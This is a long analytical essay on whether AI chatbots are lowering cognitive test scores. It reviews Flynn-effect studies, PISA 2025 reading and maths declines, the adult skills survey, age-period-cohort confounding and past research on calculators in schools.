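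The test met the requirements for strict invariance across all three years. Scores fell by 0.34 SD according to the factor model and by 0.38 SD in raw marks, with no significant difference between boys and girls. The paper converts this to a loss of 4.68 to 5.17 IQ points per decade. (It counts 2012 to 2022 as eleven years. Over ten years, the same falls come to 5.1 and 5.7 points.)

Most of the fall had happened by 2018. Scores dropped by roughly 4 to 5 points in the first six years and by only about 1 point in the next four. AI can't explain this pattern, because nearly all of the loss came years before ChatGPT.

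However, the large drop coincided with a change in the test's format, from paper in 2012 to computers in 2018 and 2022. According to the paper, the test was invariant, so the drop must be a real change in ability. I'm not fully convinced. Working on a screen may have made all 16 puzzles harder in proportion to their loadings, perhaps because pupils couldn't sketch on the page, and an invariance check can't detect that kind of change. Giving a random half of the 2018 pupils the paper version could have settled this.

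The format was the same in 2018 and 2022, so the smaller fall between those years is easier to trust. It is equivalent to about two to three and a half points per decade. The 2022 pupils were about five weeks younger on average than the 2018 pupils, which could explain a little of the fall.

The paper suggests that phones and computers may have displaced activities such as map reading, drawing and puzzles, but this is a guess because it didn't measure how pupils spent their time. Its data on nearly 20,000 pupils, which passed an invariance check, document the fall but don't explain it. In Norway, scores began to fall among men tested in the 1990s, and in 2018 Bratsberg and Rogeberg could still only rule out causes.

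### Different abilities, different directions

In 2023, Dworak and colleagues published a study of US adults who took tests online. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026) report in *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* that most abilities in that study stagnated or declined, but scores rose clearly on three-dimensional rotation, which involves imagining how an object would look from another angle. Changes in online scores may reflect changes in who visits the website from year to year, but a general drop in visitors' ability would have lowered the rotation scores too.

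Data from the latest American adult IQ test, the WAIS-5, suggest that scores in the United States have kept rising, but more slowly than expected. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, compared the scores of 186 people aged 16 to 90 who took both the new edition and the previous one in 2023, in varying order and about four weeks apart on average. The results imply that scores had risen by 1.2 points a decade since the previous edition, rather than the expected three. The figure was the same for a second group of 98 sixteen-year-olds, who took the new test and the children's version.

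Winter and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation. As in the French dispute, this is less serious than it sounds, because everyone took both editions and chance would typically move the average difference by less than half a point. The change in content between editions is again a bigger concern. Taken at face value, though, the data show scores still rising, only more slowly.

The slowdown matters in American courts, which may not sentence people with an intellectual disability to death. IQ tests with old norms give scores that are too high if the population has improved since, so experts commonly subtract 0.3 points for every year since the norming. For the previous edition, normed in 2007–8, that came to almost five points by 2023. If scores rose by only 1.2 points a decade, the right correction would be about two points. A defendant who scored 74 would get 69 with the larger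 correction, which is below the approximate diagnostic threshold of 70, but 72 with the smaller one. Experts who subtract 0.3 points a year assume that an old trend has continued, and researchers do the same when they project pre-2022 scores forward to estimate the effect of AI.

An average can also combine opposite trends. Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Platt and colleagues of abstract reasoning scores from more than 10,000 American adolescents. Scores rose by 2.3 points among 13-year-olds and fell by 1.6 among 18-year-olds. By ability, they rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. If AI helps strong pupils and harms weak ones, or the reverse, its effects will combine with differences that already existed.

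Older Europeans have mostly improved. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig analysed 128,610 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries, who joined a large survey of health and retirement between 2005 and 2022. They used only each person's first interview, so nobody had practised. The gains varied a good deal by task:

| Task | Change, in SD |
|---|---|
| Naming as many animals as possible in a minute | +0.48 |
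| Recalling a list of ten words at once | +0.38 |
| Recalling the same words after other tasks | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic (two tests) | +0.07 to +0.08 |

Much of the gain in memory and fluency was a composition effect, because later recruits had more schooling. About 29% of new recruits in 2005 had only a primary education, compared with about 7% in 2022. When the researchers accounted for age and education, the gains shrank substantially, and their size and direction differed between countries. The extra schooling may have produced real improvements in memory and fluency, but we can learn little from the overall rise about whether people with the same schooling have become sharper.

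These results are also compatible with the decline among young Norwegians. Anyone aged 50 or over in 2022 was born by 1972, before the Norwegian turning point. These people left school decades ago, and scores in their age group could keep rising for years while those of 18-year-olds fall. A survey of older adults would be just as slow to show any harm that AI does to children now at school.

Austrian scores have also risen. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,392 people aged 14 to 85 who took the same intelligence test in about 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose in every domain, by 0.21 to 0.91 SD. The largest gain was in numerical reasoning, where people continue a series of numbers, and the smallest was in verbal comprehension.

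The top of that range is hard to believe. A gain of 0.91 SD in 13 years is over ten IQ points a decade, more than three times the usual Flynn effect. The 2005 sample was not representative in age and sex, and the researchers didn't have that year's responses to individual questions, so they could properly check for item drift only between 2011 and 2018. Some improvement seems likely, but I wouldn't put much weight on the estimated size.

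### Whether abilities are drifting apart

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at number series and picture puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. It is why a single IQ score is informative, and the general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of it.

Jakob Pietschnig's research group at the University of Vienna, which produced the German, Austrian and European studies, suspects that the positive manifold is weakening because people increasingly specialise, developing the abilities their work and interests reward and neglecting others. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) calls the weakening a "noticeable driver" of the growing number of reported declines.

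The evidence is thin so far. In the Austrian data, a single general factor accounted for 90.8% of the variation in 2005 and 89.2% in 2018, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Andrzejewski and colleagues also looked at whether the gap between each person's verbal and numerical scores had grown, and found inconsistent patterns. Among older Europeans, the positive manifold (the tendency for scores on different cognitive tests to correlate positively) became somewhat stronger, with large differences between countries.

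The argument also has a gap. Correlations describe whether the same people do well on different tests, and they can change independently of average scores. If half the population gave up puzzles for languages and the other half did the opposite, the two abilities would correlate less, but neither average need fall. The German paper concedes something close to this when it says that specialisation alone should raise scores in each domain, and so can't explain the drop in figural reasoning. It also assumes that modern life rewards figural reasoning less than it used to.

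Even so, the hypothesis describes what selective offloading to AI might look like. If people let chatbots write for them but still plan their own journeys, their writing skills could decline while their spatial skills do not. A study that reported only overall IQ would miss this loss because the score averages different skills together.

### Results from 2025 and what conscript tests could add

One of the few population comparisons with data from after ChatGPT's release concerns attention. In *No Age of Inattention*, Pietschnig and colleagues (2026) compared Austrian adults recruited in 2025 with the representative samples used to norm three attention tests between 2000 and 2004. The old samples had 220, 267 and 325 people, and the new ones matched them in size and demographics.

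Selective attention, the ability to pick out what matters and ignore the rest, improved by 0.12 SD. The ability to manage interference from competing information stayed about the same. Sustained attention, the ability to focus on a task for a long time, may have declined by 0.27 SD, equivalent to four IQ points. People did slightly better than before on most measures of accuracy.

With samples this small, chance alone would typically produce differences of 0.08 to 0.1 SD, so the improvement in selective attention may not be real. The decline in sustained attention is large enough to take more seriously, but we can't attribute it to AI or phones because the study has only two time points, more than twenty years apart. The 2025 result would be the same whether sustained attention fell steadily, dropped before 2015 and then stabilized, or stayed level until 2022 and then dropped.

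More time points help, but even a long series can mislead researchers if its trend changes direction. Norwegian scores rose for decades, then began to fall around 1993. If ChatGPT had come out that year, a researcher who extended the old trend and compared it with the actual scores would have found a large, growing shortfall and wrongly blamed chatbots for it.

The Nordic conscript tests are an obvious place to look for an effect of AI because they cover large numbers of supervised 18-year-olds every year. But several of these series are changing just when researchers need them to stay the same. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that Sweden introduced a redesigned test in 2025, with six subtests and new scoring. Old and new Swedish scores will be comparable only if the armed forces link the two versions. The Danish test has hardly changed since 1957, apart from its move to computers in 2010–11.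 Finland still uses a paper test from 1981, which preserves continuity, but the words and arithmetic problems have had decades to become outdated.

Norway is exploring whether to let conscripts take its test unsupervised at home. If it does, they could use chatbots to answer the questions, and a rise in scores might reflect only chatbot use.

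## Separating AI from everything else that happened in the same years

Suppose a country keeps its test unchanged, supervises everyone who takes it, and finds that the average fell by two points between 2025 and 2035. AI might have weakened everyone's thinking during that decade, the test-takers might have been older on average, or cohorts that learned less at school might have replaced cohorts that learned more. Demographers call the difficulty of separating these explanations the age, period and cohort problem, and collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't solve it.

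### Two stories that fit the same scores

An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, such as slower reactions. A period effect reaches people of all ages at the same time, and a cohort effect stays with people born in the same years. The simplest model gives each of them a constant slope:

score = constant + a × age + p × year + c × birth year

A person's age is always the year minus their birth year, give or take a birthday. Now pick any number k, add it to the age slope, subtract it from the period slope and add it to the cohort slope. Each predicted score changes by

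k × age − k × year + k × birth year = k × (age − year + birth year) = 0

The new slopes therefore fit the data exactly as well as the old ones, whatever k is.

Suppose 20-year-olds and 30-year-olds both average 100 on a cognitive test in 2025 and 98 in 2035. One explanation is that something in those years, perhaps AI, lowered everyone's score by 0.2 points a year, while age and birth year made no difference. But the averages would be the same if people lost 0.3 points with each year of age, each birth year started 0.3 points below the one before, and something in those years raised everyone's score by 0.1 points a year.

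| People tested | Average score | If the decade harmed everyone | If the decade helped everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 in 2025, born 2005 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Aged 30 in 2025, born 1995 | 100 | 100 | 100 − 3 (older) + 3 (earlier cohort) |
| Aged 20 in 2035, born 2015 | 98 | 100 − 2 (decade) | 100 + 1 (decade) − 3 (later cohort) |
| Aged 30 in 2035, born 2005 | 98 | 100 − 2 (decade) | 100 + 1 (decade) − 3 (older) |

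People born in 2005 appear in the table twice, ten years apart, and their score fell by two points. The drop could come from aging, from the events of that decade, or from both, and following this group alone can't separate them.

The scores do fix some combinations of the slopes. The age and period slopes must add up to −0.2, because that is how much a person's score changes each year. The period and cohort slopes must also add up to −0.2, the yearly change among people of any given age. So a researcher who knows one slope from other evidence can work out the other two. If ability stays level between 20 and 30, the age slope is zero and the decade did harm people. Even a rough estimate of the age slope can be enough. If it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the period slope lies between −0.3 and −0.1, which still means harm. But such estimates usually come from older studies of ageing, whose data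 had the same problem.

Some analysts choose between the explanations by assuming that two neighbouring cohorts, such as people born in 2004 and 2005, are equal. Although these cohorts probably differ little, assuming they are equal forces the cohort slope to zero in this example, and so selects the first explanation without any evidence for it.

Relying on sudden changes is safer, because the trade-off between the three slopes applies only to straight lines. If scores dropped sharply in 2023 among 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds alike, ageing and birth year would be poor explanations, because people born forty years apart would all have had to get worse in the same year. This reasoning assumes that the effects of ageing and birth year are gradual, which is much easier to believe than any particular value for a slope. It still identifies only a period effect, and AI is one of many things that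 happened in the period.

### What PISA 2025 measured

The most extensive test results since ChatGPT's release come from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has run PISA since 2000 and published the latest results on 8 September 2026. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took the test in 2025, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds.

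Pupils take the two-hour test on a computer at school. They don't revise for it and it doesn't affect their grades. They work without a chatbot, so PISA measures unaided performance, mostly in skills that schools teach. Each round covers one subject in detail and the others more briefly. According to the OECD's *What is PISA?*, the main subject was reading in 2018, mathematics in 2022 and science in 2025.

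PISA scores had a standard deviation of about 100 points when the OECD set up the scale. 15-year-olds typically gain about 20 points in a year, but this varies by country. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the gain at around 10 points in Serbia and 25 in the United Kingdom.

The averages for OECD countries were the lowest on record in all three subjects. The ten-year changes below for reading and mathematics come from the OECD's announcement of the results, and the one for science comes from *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), a guide to the results by the OECD's education director. The three-year changes come from the OECD's *Executive Summary*. The middle column is the ten-year change minus the three-year change.

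| Subject | 2015 to 2025 | 2015 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | −14 | −14 |
| Mathematics | −22 | −13 | −9 |
| Science | −7 | −4 | −3 (not statistically significant) |

Pupils' average reading score fell as much in the last three years as in the previous seven. A 14-point drop is about 0.14 SD, equivalent to two points on an IQ scale. That is twice the effect AI might plausibly have on a population, so the timing looks suspicious.

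PISA avoids part of the age problem by testing only 15-year-olds. But each test year then brings a different birth year, so PISA can't separate the effects of the two. The pupils of 2025 were born around 2009. If they read worse than the pupils of 2022, the cause could be something that happened to everyone after 2022, or they could already have been behind at the age of ten.

Results from PIRLS, an international reading test for 9- and 10-year-olds, support the second possibility. Schleicher reports that earlier falls in PIRLS foreshadowed most of the falls in PISA reading. The latest PIRLS round he used was in 2021, before ChatGPT. The two tests don't cover exactly the same pupils, since those born in 2009 were too young for PIRLS in 2016 and too old for it in 2021. Still, if slightly older and younger children were already reading worse in primary school, much of the decline cannot be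 due to chatbots.

### Whether reading fell faster than expected

Reading scores were falling long before chatbots were widely used. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) reports that scores peaked at 501 points in 2012 and had fallen to 466 by 2025. To measure any effect of AI, researchers therefore have to estimate how far scores would have fallen without it.

That estimate depends heavily on the choice of earlier years. Schleicher reports that reading scores have fallen 25 points since 2018, so by subtraction they fell about 3 points from 2015 to 2018, 11 from 2018 to 2022, and 14 from 2022 to 2025. The yearly decline was about 1 point in the first period, 2.75 in the second, and 4.7 in the third.

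| Assumption about the earlier trend | Expected change, 2022 to 2025 | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scores keep falling at the average rate of 2015 to 2022 | −6 | 8 |
| Scores keep falling at the rate of 2018 to 2022 | −8 | 6 |
| The decline keeps speeding up as it did before 2022 | about −14 | none |

An analyst could use the top row to blame AI for the decline or the bottom row to argue that AI wasn't responsible. The bottom row is based on only three earlier rounds and assumes that the decline would have kept accelerating, which it might not have. The top row assumes a straight-line trend, but the decline was already accelerating before 2022.

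In mathematics, by contrast, scores held roughly level until 2018, then fell by a record 15 points by 2022 and another 9 by 2025, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). The decline slowed slightly, from 3.75 points a year to 3. Chatbots can do algebra homework as readily as essays, so any sudden loss they caused should probably appear in mathematics scores too.

However, if school closures caused a one-off loss between 2018 and 2022, scores should have partly recovered afterwards, and extending the rate of decline from those years gives too pessimistic a forecast. In that case, even a slower decline in mathematics after 2022 is worse than expected.

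Linking error, the uncertainty in placing tests from different years on one scale, makes small departures from a trend hard to trust. The OECD includes it when testing whether a change is statistically significant. Linking error is the main reason a 3-point change in science can be indistinguishable from zero even when averaged over hundreds of thousands of pupils. The method of estimating it changed with PISA 2015, and the old and new estimates reflect partly different kinds of uncertainty.

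Linking error is too small to explain a 14-point fall in reading, but it could explain the extra fall beyond the trend, which depends on the scales of three separate rounds. If the 2022 scores came out 2 points too high, the fall after 2022 would look 2 points too large and the fall before 2022 would look 2 points too small. The expected fall over the next three years would then be 1.5 points too small. Together these errors would produce an apparent extra fall of 3.5 points even if there were none. If each round's scale is uncertain by 2 points, the extra fall in the table's second row has a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction, so the true value behind an estimate of 6 points could easily be zero.

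### Hasty reading and effort

PISA 2025 also recorded more hasty reading, in which pupils answer quickly and wrongly. Schleicher reports that it nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. For the short statements that open the reading test and measure reading fluency, the OECD reports that the share of hasty readers rose from almost 7% to 11%.

Hasty reading probably accounts for only a modest part of the decline. If it lowers a pupil's score by 100 points, a full standard deviation, then a rise in the share of pupils who read hastily from about 5% to 9% would lower the average by 4 points, out of the 25 lost since 2018. The comparison also spans the pandemic and two years of chatbots, so it provides little evidence of when pupils began to rush.

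Pupils also reported making less effort on the 2025 test than in 2018 or 2022. If lost effort explained the whole decline, the cause might be boredom with an exam that doesn't count. The evidence for this is mixed. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compares pupils randomly assigned to take the reading test in the first hour with those assigned to take it in the second. The second group scored more than 10 points lower, as expected if pupils get tired or bored. But this gap hasn't grown since 2018, and in most countries scores fell at least as much among pupils who started with reading.

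The PISA questionnaire includes statements that contradict each other, such as "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school", so a pupil who gives the same answer to all of them isn't paying attention. Slightly fewer pupils did this in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. Pupils therefore seem to have tried about as hard on the questionnaire as before, even though they rushed more of the reading. This makes general boredom with PISA an unlikely explanation for the rushing, and a loss of patience with demanding text a more likely one.

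Pupils' performance fell especially steeply on some tasks with longer texts. Between 2018 and 2022, it fell most on tasks that required them to evaluate what they read or combine several sources, and least on finding a single fact. This part of the decline happened before chatbots were available, although it affected skills that one might expect chatbots to weaken.

### Rival explanations

The pupils tested in 2025 were 10 or 11 when the pandemic closed schools in 2020. If lost lessons explained the recent fall in reading scores, scores should have fallen most in countries with long closures, but the OECD found no simple relationship between how long schools closed and later reading trends. Sweden closed no schools in the first months of the pandemic, yet its reading scores fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks, and its scores barely changed.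 This rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, because the pandemic may also have changed habits that outlasted it.

School absence also rose during these years. The OECD reports that the average share of fourth-graders in its member countries who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. If frequent absence had increased by a similar amount among 15-year-olds, and each additional absentee had fallen two years behind (40 points), the average score would drop by less than 2 points. Absence could therefore have contributed to the decline in reading, but it could explain most of the decline only if absentees had suffered very large losses.

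The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that pupils spent slightly less time on digital devices in 2025 than in 2022, and that the share in schools that ban phones rose from 34% to nearly half. The fall in screen time is the opposite of what we would expect if phones, which many parents would blame first, explained the changes since 2022. However, the share of pupils who browse social media for more than an hour a day grew by almost six percentage points.

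Phones could still explain the fall if their effect builds up through childhood. Pupils tested in 2025 were younger when smartphones became common than those tested in 2022, and would have had longer to lose the habit of reading. PISA data cannot separate such a cohort effect from the effect of something that happened to everyone after 2022.

The decline in reading for pleasure helps to explain why scores were already falling before ChatGPT, but it can't explain why they fell faster after 2022 unless it also sped up then. More pupils in 2018 than in 2009 told the OECD that they read only when they had to.

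Changes in who takes the test are a weaker explanation, since the OECD found that the changing mix of pupils doesn't account for the overall decline. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils and by only 4 among disadvantaged ones. An influx of disadvantaged pupils would lower the overall average without lowering the scores of advantaged pupils.

Results for single countries can be less reliable. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) quotes the OECD's warning that, because too few American schools responded, it could not rule out bias or say whether any bias would make the US average too high or too low.

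The large fall among advantaged pupils deserves more attention than it has received. Schleicher reports that the reading gap between rich and poor pupils shrank by 11 points between 2018 and 2025. It shrank by about 16 points after 2022, so it must have widened by about 5 points before then. We would expect this reversal if richer pupils had taken up chatbots sooner and read less as a result. It could also reflect school absences that their parents, newly able to work from home, had allowed. PISA first included questions about AI in 2025, so its data can't show which pupils started using it early.

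### Pupils who use AI and pupils who don't

PISA 2025 asked pupils how often they used chatbots for four purposes: to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft texts for writing assignments, and to help them learn. The answers ranged from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day". Across OECD countries, 46% of pupils used a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn.

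Pupils who used AI to summarise, research or draft scored about 20 points lower in science, on average, than those who didn't. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports a larger difference between pupils who never or almost never drafted with AI, who averaged 509 in science, and those who did so daily or almost daily, who averaged 481. But pupils who used AI once or twice a week to help them learn did about as well as those who never used it for that purpose.

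The OECD warns that these differences may not be causal, because struggling pupils may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The direction of the difference also varies by country. Pupils who regularly used chatbots for drafting scored 29 points lower than their classmates in Canada, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao. Chatbots could have different effects in different schools, but a simpler explanation is that the heaviest users are weak pupils in Canada and keen ones in Thailand.

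Most of the 28-point gap probably existed before the daily drafters started using AI. The gap equals about 1.4 years of learning, and ChatGPT had been out for only about two and a half years when most pupils took the test. If AI had caused the whole gap, daily drafters would have missed more than half of the science they would normally have learned in that time. That is a large effect for help with writing, although some of them may also have used AI for many other things.

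Sawchuk (2026) reports in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* that about one in three pupils used AI to draft written assignments. If this had lowered each of their science scores by 20 points, the average would have fallen by almost 7 points. It fell by 3, which is within the margin of error. A 20-point loss would therefore require that scores would have risen by about 4 points without AI, after years of decline.

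Comparing changes across countries is more informative than comparing pupils at one moment, because it removes whatever made a country strong or weak to begin with. In ten of the education systems in PISA 2025, more than 40% of pupils drafted with AI at least weekly. Nine of them have comparable reading scores for 2022:

| Education system | Change in reading, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Philippines | +20 |
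| Türkiye | +16 |
| United Arab Emirates | +15 |
| Thailand | +13 |
| Saudi Arabia | +5 |
| Mongolia | −4 |
| Singapore | −8 |
| Ukrainian regions | −8 |
| Macao | −9 |

All nine did better than the OECD average change of −14 points. In Japan and Estonia, where pupils use AI less for schoolwork, scores fell by 13 and 12 points. This doesn't show that AI helps, because Türkiye's reading scores had been trending upward since 2015, and poorer systems may have had more room to catch up. But if chatbots were the main cause of the worldwide fall in reading scores, it would be odd for the heaviest users to have done better than average.

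All of this depends on what pupils say about their own habits. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*, an expert points out that PISA's data on technology and AI come largely from pupils' perceptions rather than classroom observation. Pupils who consider drafting with AI cheating may deny doing it. If strong pupils deny it more often than weak ones, the non-users' average will be too high and the gap will look larger than it is.

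### A baseline for adults

PISA does not test adults, who mostly use AI at work. The best starting point for measuring changes in their skills is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). In its second cycle, about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies took tests of literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving (reaching a goal when the situation keeps changing). An interviewer was present, usually in the person's home, so chatbot use during the tests was not a concern.

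Most of the interviews took place between September 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some people in the baseline may already have used it, but most adults had not started using chatbots, and those who had could hardly have lost much skill in a few months.

Adult skills were already falling in many countries before AI was widely used. Between the first cycle of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which most countries held in 2011–12, and the second, average literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark and was stable or lower elsewhere. If a researcher repeats the tests in the 2030s and finds a further fall, it will be hard to tell, as with PISA, whether AI contributed or the earlier trend simply continued. The earlier trend is also harder to estimate than with PISA, because two cycles before AI show only one change.

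Unlike PISA, the survey covers a wide age range, so researchers can compare people born in the 1980s with people born in the 1960s and see whether scores at all ages start to fall together. They can also compare occupations, using the jobs people reported. If literacy later falls among office workers, who have taken up AI quickly, but holds steady among bricklayers of the same age, neither ageing nor a general period effect would explain the difference, although changes in who becomes an office worker still might. The questionnaire predates ChatGPT and contains nothing about chatbots, so later researchers will have to infer people's early exposure from their occupations.

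### Why gradual adoption hides an effect

Researchers often study the effect of a new law or product with an interrupted time series. They take repeated measurements before and after a known date, extend the earlier trend, and look for a departure from it. A typical model is

score = starting level + old trend × year + jump + bend × years since the change

The jump is a sudden shift at the date of the change, and the bend is a lasting difference in the trend afterwards. A seat-belt law, for example, might produce a downward jump in road deaths within a month, since drivers have to comply from the day it takes effect. With years of monthly figures before and after the law, few other explanations would fit the timing.

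PISA is poorly suited to this method. It takes place every three or four years, and 2025 is the only round since ChatGPT's release, so researchers can't tell a sudden shift in scores from a change in their trend. Annual tests, such as those for Nordic conscripts, are better.

The effect of AI is hard to detect even with annual tests, because people didn't all start using AI in November 2022. In Rainie and Anderson's polls, weekly use among American adults was still growing between early 2025 and May 2026. Any loss of skill through lack of practice would take further time to appear. The expected effect is therefore a gradual change in the trend of scores, which is much harder to find than a sudden jump.

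Suppose AI eventually lowers average scores by 3 IQ points, a very large effect, and each year's average moves by about 1 point at random. Suppose also that researchers have five annual tests from before AI and five from after. If scores fall by the full 3 points at once, the drop is about 2.3 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance result), which most researchers would accept as real. If scores fall by 0.3 points a year instead, the change in trend is only 0.7 times its standard error, and researchers could not distinguish it from noise. With ten annual tests before AI and ten after, the ratio for the gradual decline rises to about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 2.

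Waiting longer also adds rival explanations. Over ten years, schools change their curricula, migration rises or falls, and children who missed lessons in the pandemic grow up and leave the sample. Each of these can change a trend as gradually as AI would. An interrupted time series assumes that nothing else changes at the same time, so it gives very little protection against these explanations when the period of change lasts a decade.

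## Calculators and the question of which abilities still matter

If researchers got past these difficulties and showed that AI had made a country's adults worse at arithmetic, they would still have to decide how much that mattered. Most adults can't work out a square root by hand, and few mind, because a calculator does it in a second.

When a tool is always at hand, people need fewer skills without it, so a fall in unaided performance may be a loss, a sensible reallocation of practice, or both. For example, if a school cut long division from 100 hours to 40 and spent the other 60 on statistics, its pupils would get worse at long division and better at statistics, and they might well be better prepared for adult life. If the school wasted the 60 hours instead, a long-division test would show the same decline, but the pupils would have gained nothing in return.

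The long-division questions are exactly as hard as before, so this isn't item drift. Only their importance has changed, which no statistical check on the test can detect.

### Effects with a tool and effects of a tool

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which are changes in what people can do while working with it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes that remain when they work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist may keep better time while it ticks, which is an effect *with* the metronome. If she still keeps better time after switching it off, that is an effect *of* the metronome.

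The "effects with" a tool show up in how people perform while using it, and the "effects of" a tool show up in how their performance without it changes. Effects of a tool can be good, as when practising with a metronome improves a musician's timing without one. Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully people use the tool. A pupil who guesses the answer before pressing the equals key gets some practice at estimation that copying down the display doesn't provide.

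### What the calculator trials found

Calculators are a good precedent for AI because researchers have studied them for decades and they take over one skill that is easy to test. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 reports on pupils from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. People usually cite the 1986 article in which Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results. Most of the reports were doctoral dissertations from 1969 to 1982. They compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who studied the same mathematics without them, and yielded 529 effect sizes, or differences between the groups in standard deviations.

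Pupils of average ability who used calculators alongside traditional lessons later did better with pencil and paper, in both basic exercises and problem solving. Pupils of high or low ability showed no gain or loss in pencil-and-paper work. In Grade 4, however, when American pupils are nine or ten, sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

The negative result in Grade 4 could be due to chance, since there were so many grades to compare. Brian Smith's later meta-analysis of 24 studies found no significant effect on achievement in grades four to six. But children of that age are still learning to multiply and divide on paper, so a calculator could replace much of the practice they need. Hembree also had very few studies of younger children, so the evidence is thinnest at the ages where harm seems most likely.

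Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis also included few studies of the early grades. Fewer than a fifth of its 54 studies included pupils in Grade 4 or below, as Loveless (2004) points out in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*. Ellington advised teachers of the early grades to reserve calculators for experimenting and developing concepts.

The results also depend heavily on whether the final test allowed calculators. Loveless reports that in thirteen studies that allowed them, the calculator groups came out 0.43 SD ahead in computation. In fifteen studies that did not, the lead was 0.03 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first figure mostly reflects how well pupils compute with a calculator, since those who have practised on one are better at using it. Only the second measures how calculator use affected the pupils' own computation skills.

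An effect of 0.03 SD is reassuring, but less so for anyone worried about a whole population. If each of the fifteen studies had tested 100 pupils, the margin of error would be about ±0.1 SD. The result would then barely rule out a true loss of 0.07 SD, or one IQ point, which is about the size of effect that researchers hope to detect for AI.

Later reviews have mostly agreed that calculators do no harm if teachers keep teaching arithmetic. Hodgen (2018) wrote *Evidence for Review of Mathematics Teaching* for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a British charity, drawing on 66 meta-analyses that covered more than 3,000 studies. In its summary for teachers, *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, the charity concludes that calculators help "provided pupils are taught mental methods alongside". Its press release, *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths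 teaching*, recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day.

Some projects followed children for longer. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) describes one, known as CAN, that had no clear long-term effect on pupils' results overall. Afterwards, though, its pupils were more likely than others to calculate in their heads, and they chose more efficient methods. In an Australian project, children with long experience of calculators understood numbers better, especially place value (why the 3 in 35 means thirty). These results are encouraging, but there were few comparative studies. Children's access to calculators at home, which probably varies with family income, also makes comparisons harder.

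### What the trials leave out

In the trials that Hembree pooled, both groups studied the same mathematics, so the trials measured the effect of calculators with lessons held constant, but lessons change when a whole country adopts calculators. In 1989 the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) called for schools to put less emphasis on paper-and-pencil computation. By 2000, according to Loveless, all but two states had modelled their standards on the NCTM's. If pupils learned less arithmetic as a result, a trial would not have detected it, because the control group would have learned less too.

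A British survey suggests how calculators could affect pupils' skills by changing what schools teach. Jones and Tanner (1998) gave more than 1,500 pupils at the start of Year 8, aged about 12, an arithmetic test without calculators. The pupils did about as well as those in earlier studies on whole numbers and decimals but worse on fractions, probably because schools no longer taught fractions extensively at that age. Calculators may have contributed to that change in teaching by making fractions seem less useful, so scores could have fallen even if no pupil lost a skill by using one.

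Trials are also too short to show what happens to people who leave school at 18 and then do no sums by hand for forty years. They also hold everything else constant, including what employers expect and what parents practise with their children at home. To study these effects, researchers have to look at national trends, which reflect every influence at once and so make it impossible to separate one cause from another.

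### Unaided arithmetic in national tests

The best American evidence comes from the long-term trend version of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that had hardly changed since 1973. Loveless used only the pure computation questions and left out word problems, which reduces the risk that dated wording explains any change. Scores without calculators mostly rose in the 1980s. In the 1990s they fell at all three ages tested, except on percentages.

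For nine-year-olds, the test also included a small experiment. A random subsample had calculators available for ten questions that other pupils answered with pencil and paper. In 1999 the two groups performed very differently:

| Questions | Correct without a calculator | Correct with one available |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78% | 87% |
| Subtraction | 60% | 89% |
| Multiplication | 43% | 88% |
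| Division | 48% | 77% |
| All ten | 57% | 85% |

Pupils' results with and without calculators moved in opposite directions over the 1990s, so one set of results would have been a misleading guide to the other. The share of correct answers fell from 59% to 57% without calculators but rose from 83% to 85% with them. The gap between white and black pupils also widened by 3.1 percentage points without calculators and narrowed by 4.1 points with them.

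These are small changes on ten questions, and a different ten might have shown different changes. Staff at NAEP objected that Loveless had left out relevant questions, according to a commentary from the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank. Johnny Lott, a former NCTM president, points out that nine- and thirteen-year-olds made steady progress on the trend test as a whole between 1973 and 1996, without calculators. Computation scores could still have dipped during the 1990s, because the test also covers other mathematics and the gains of the 1980s were large.

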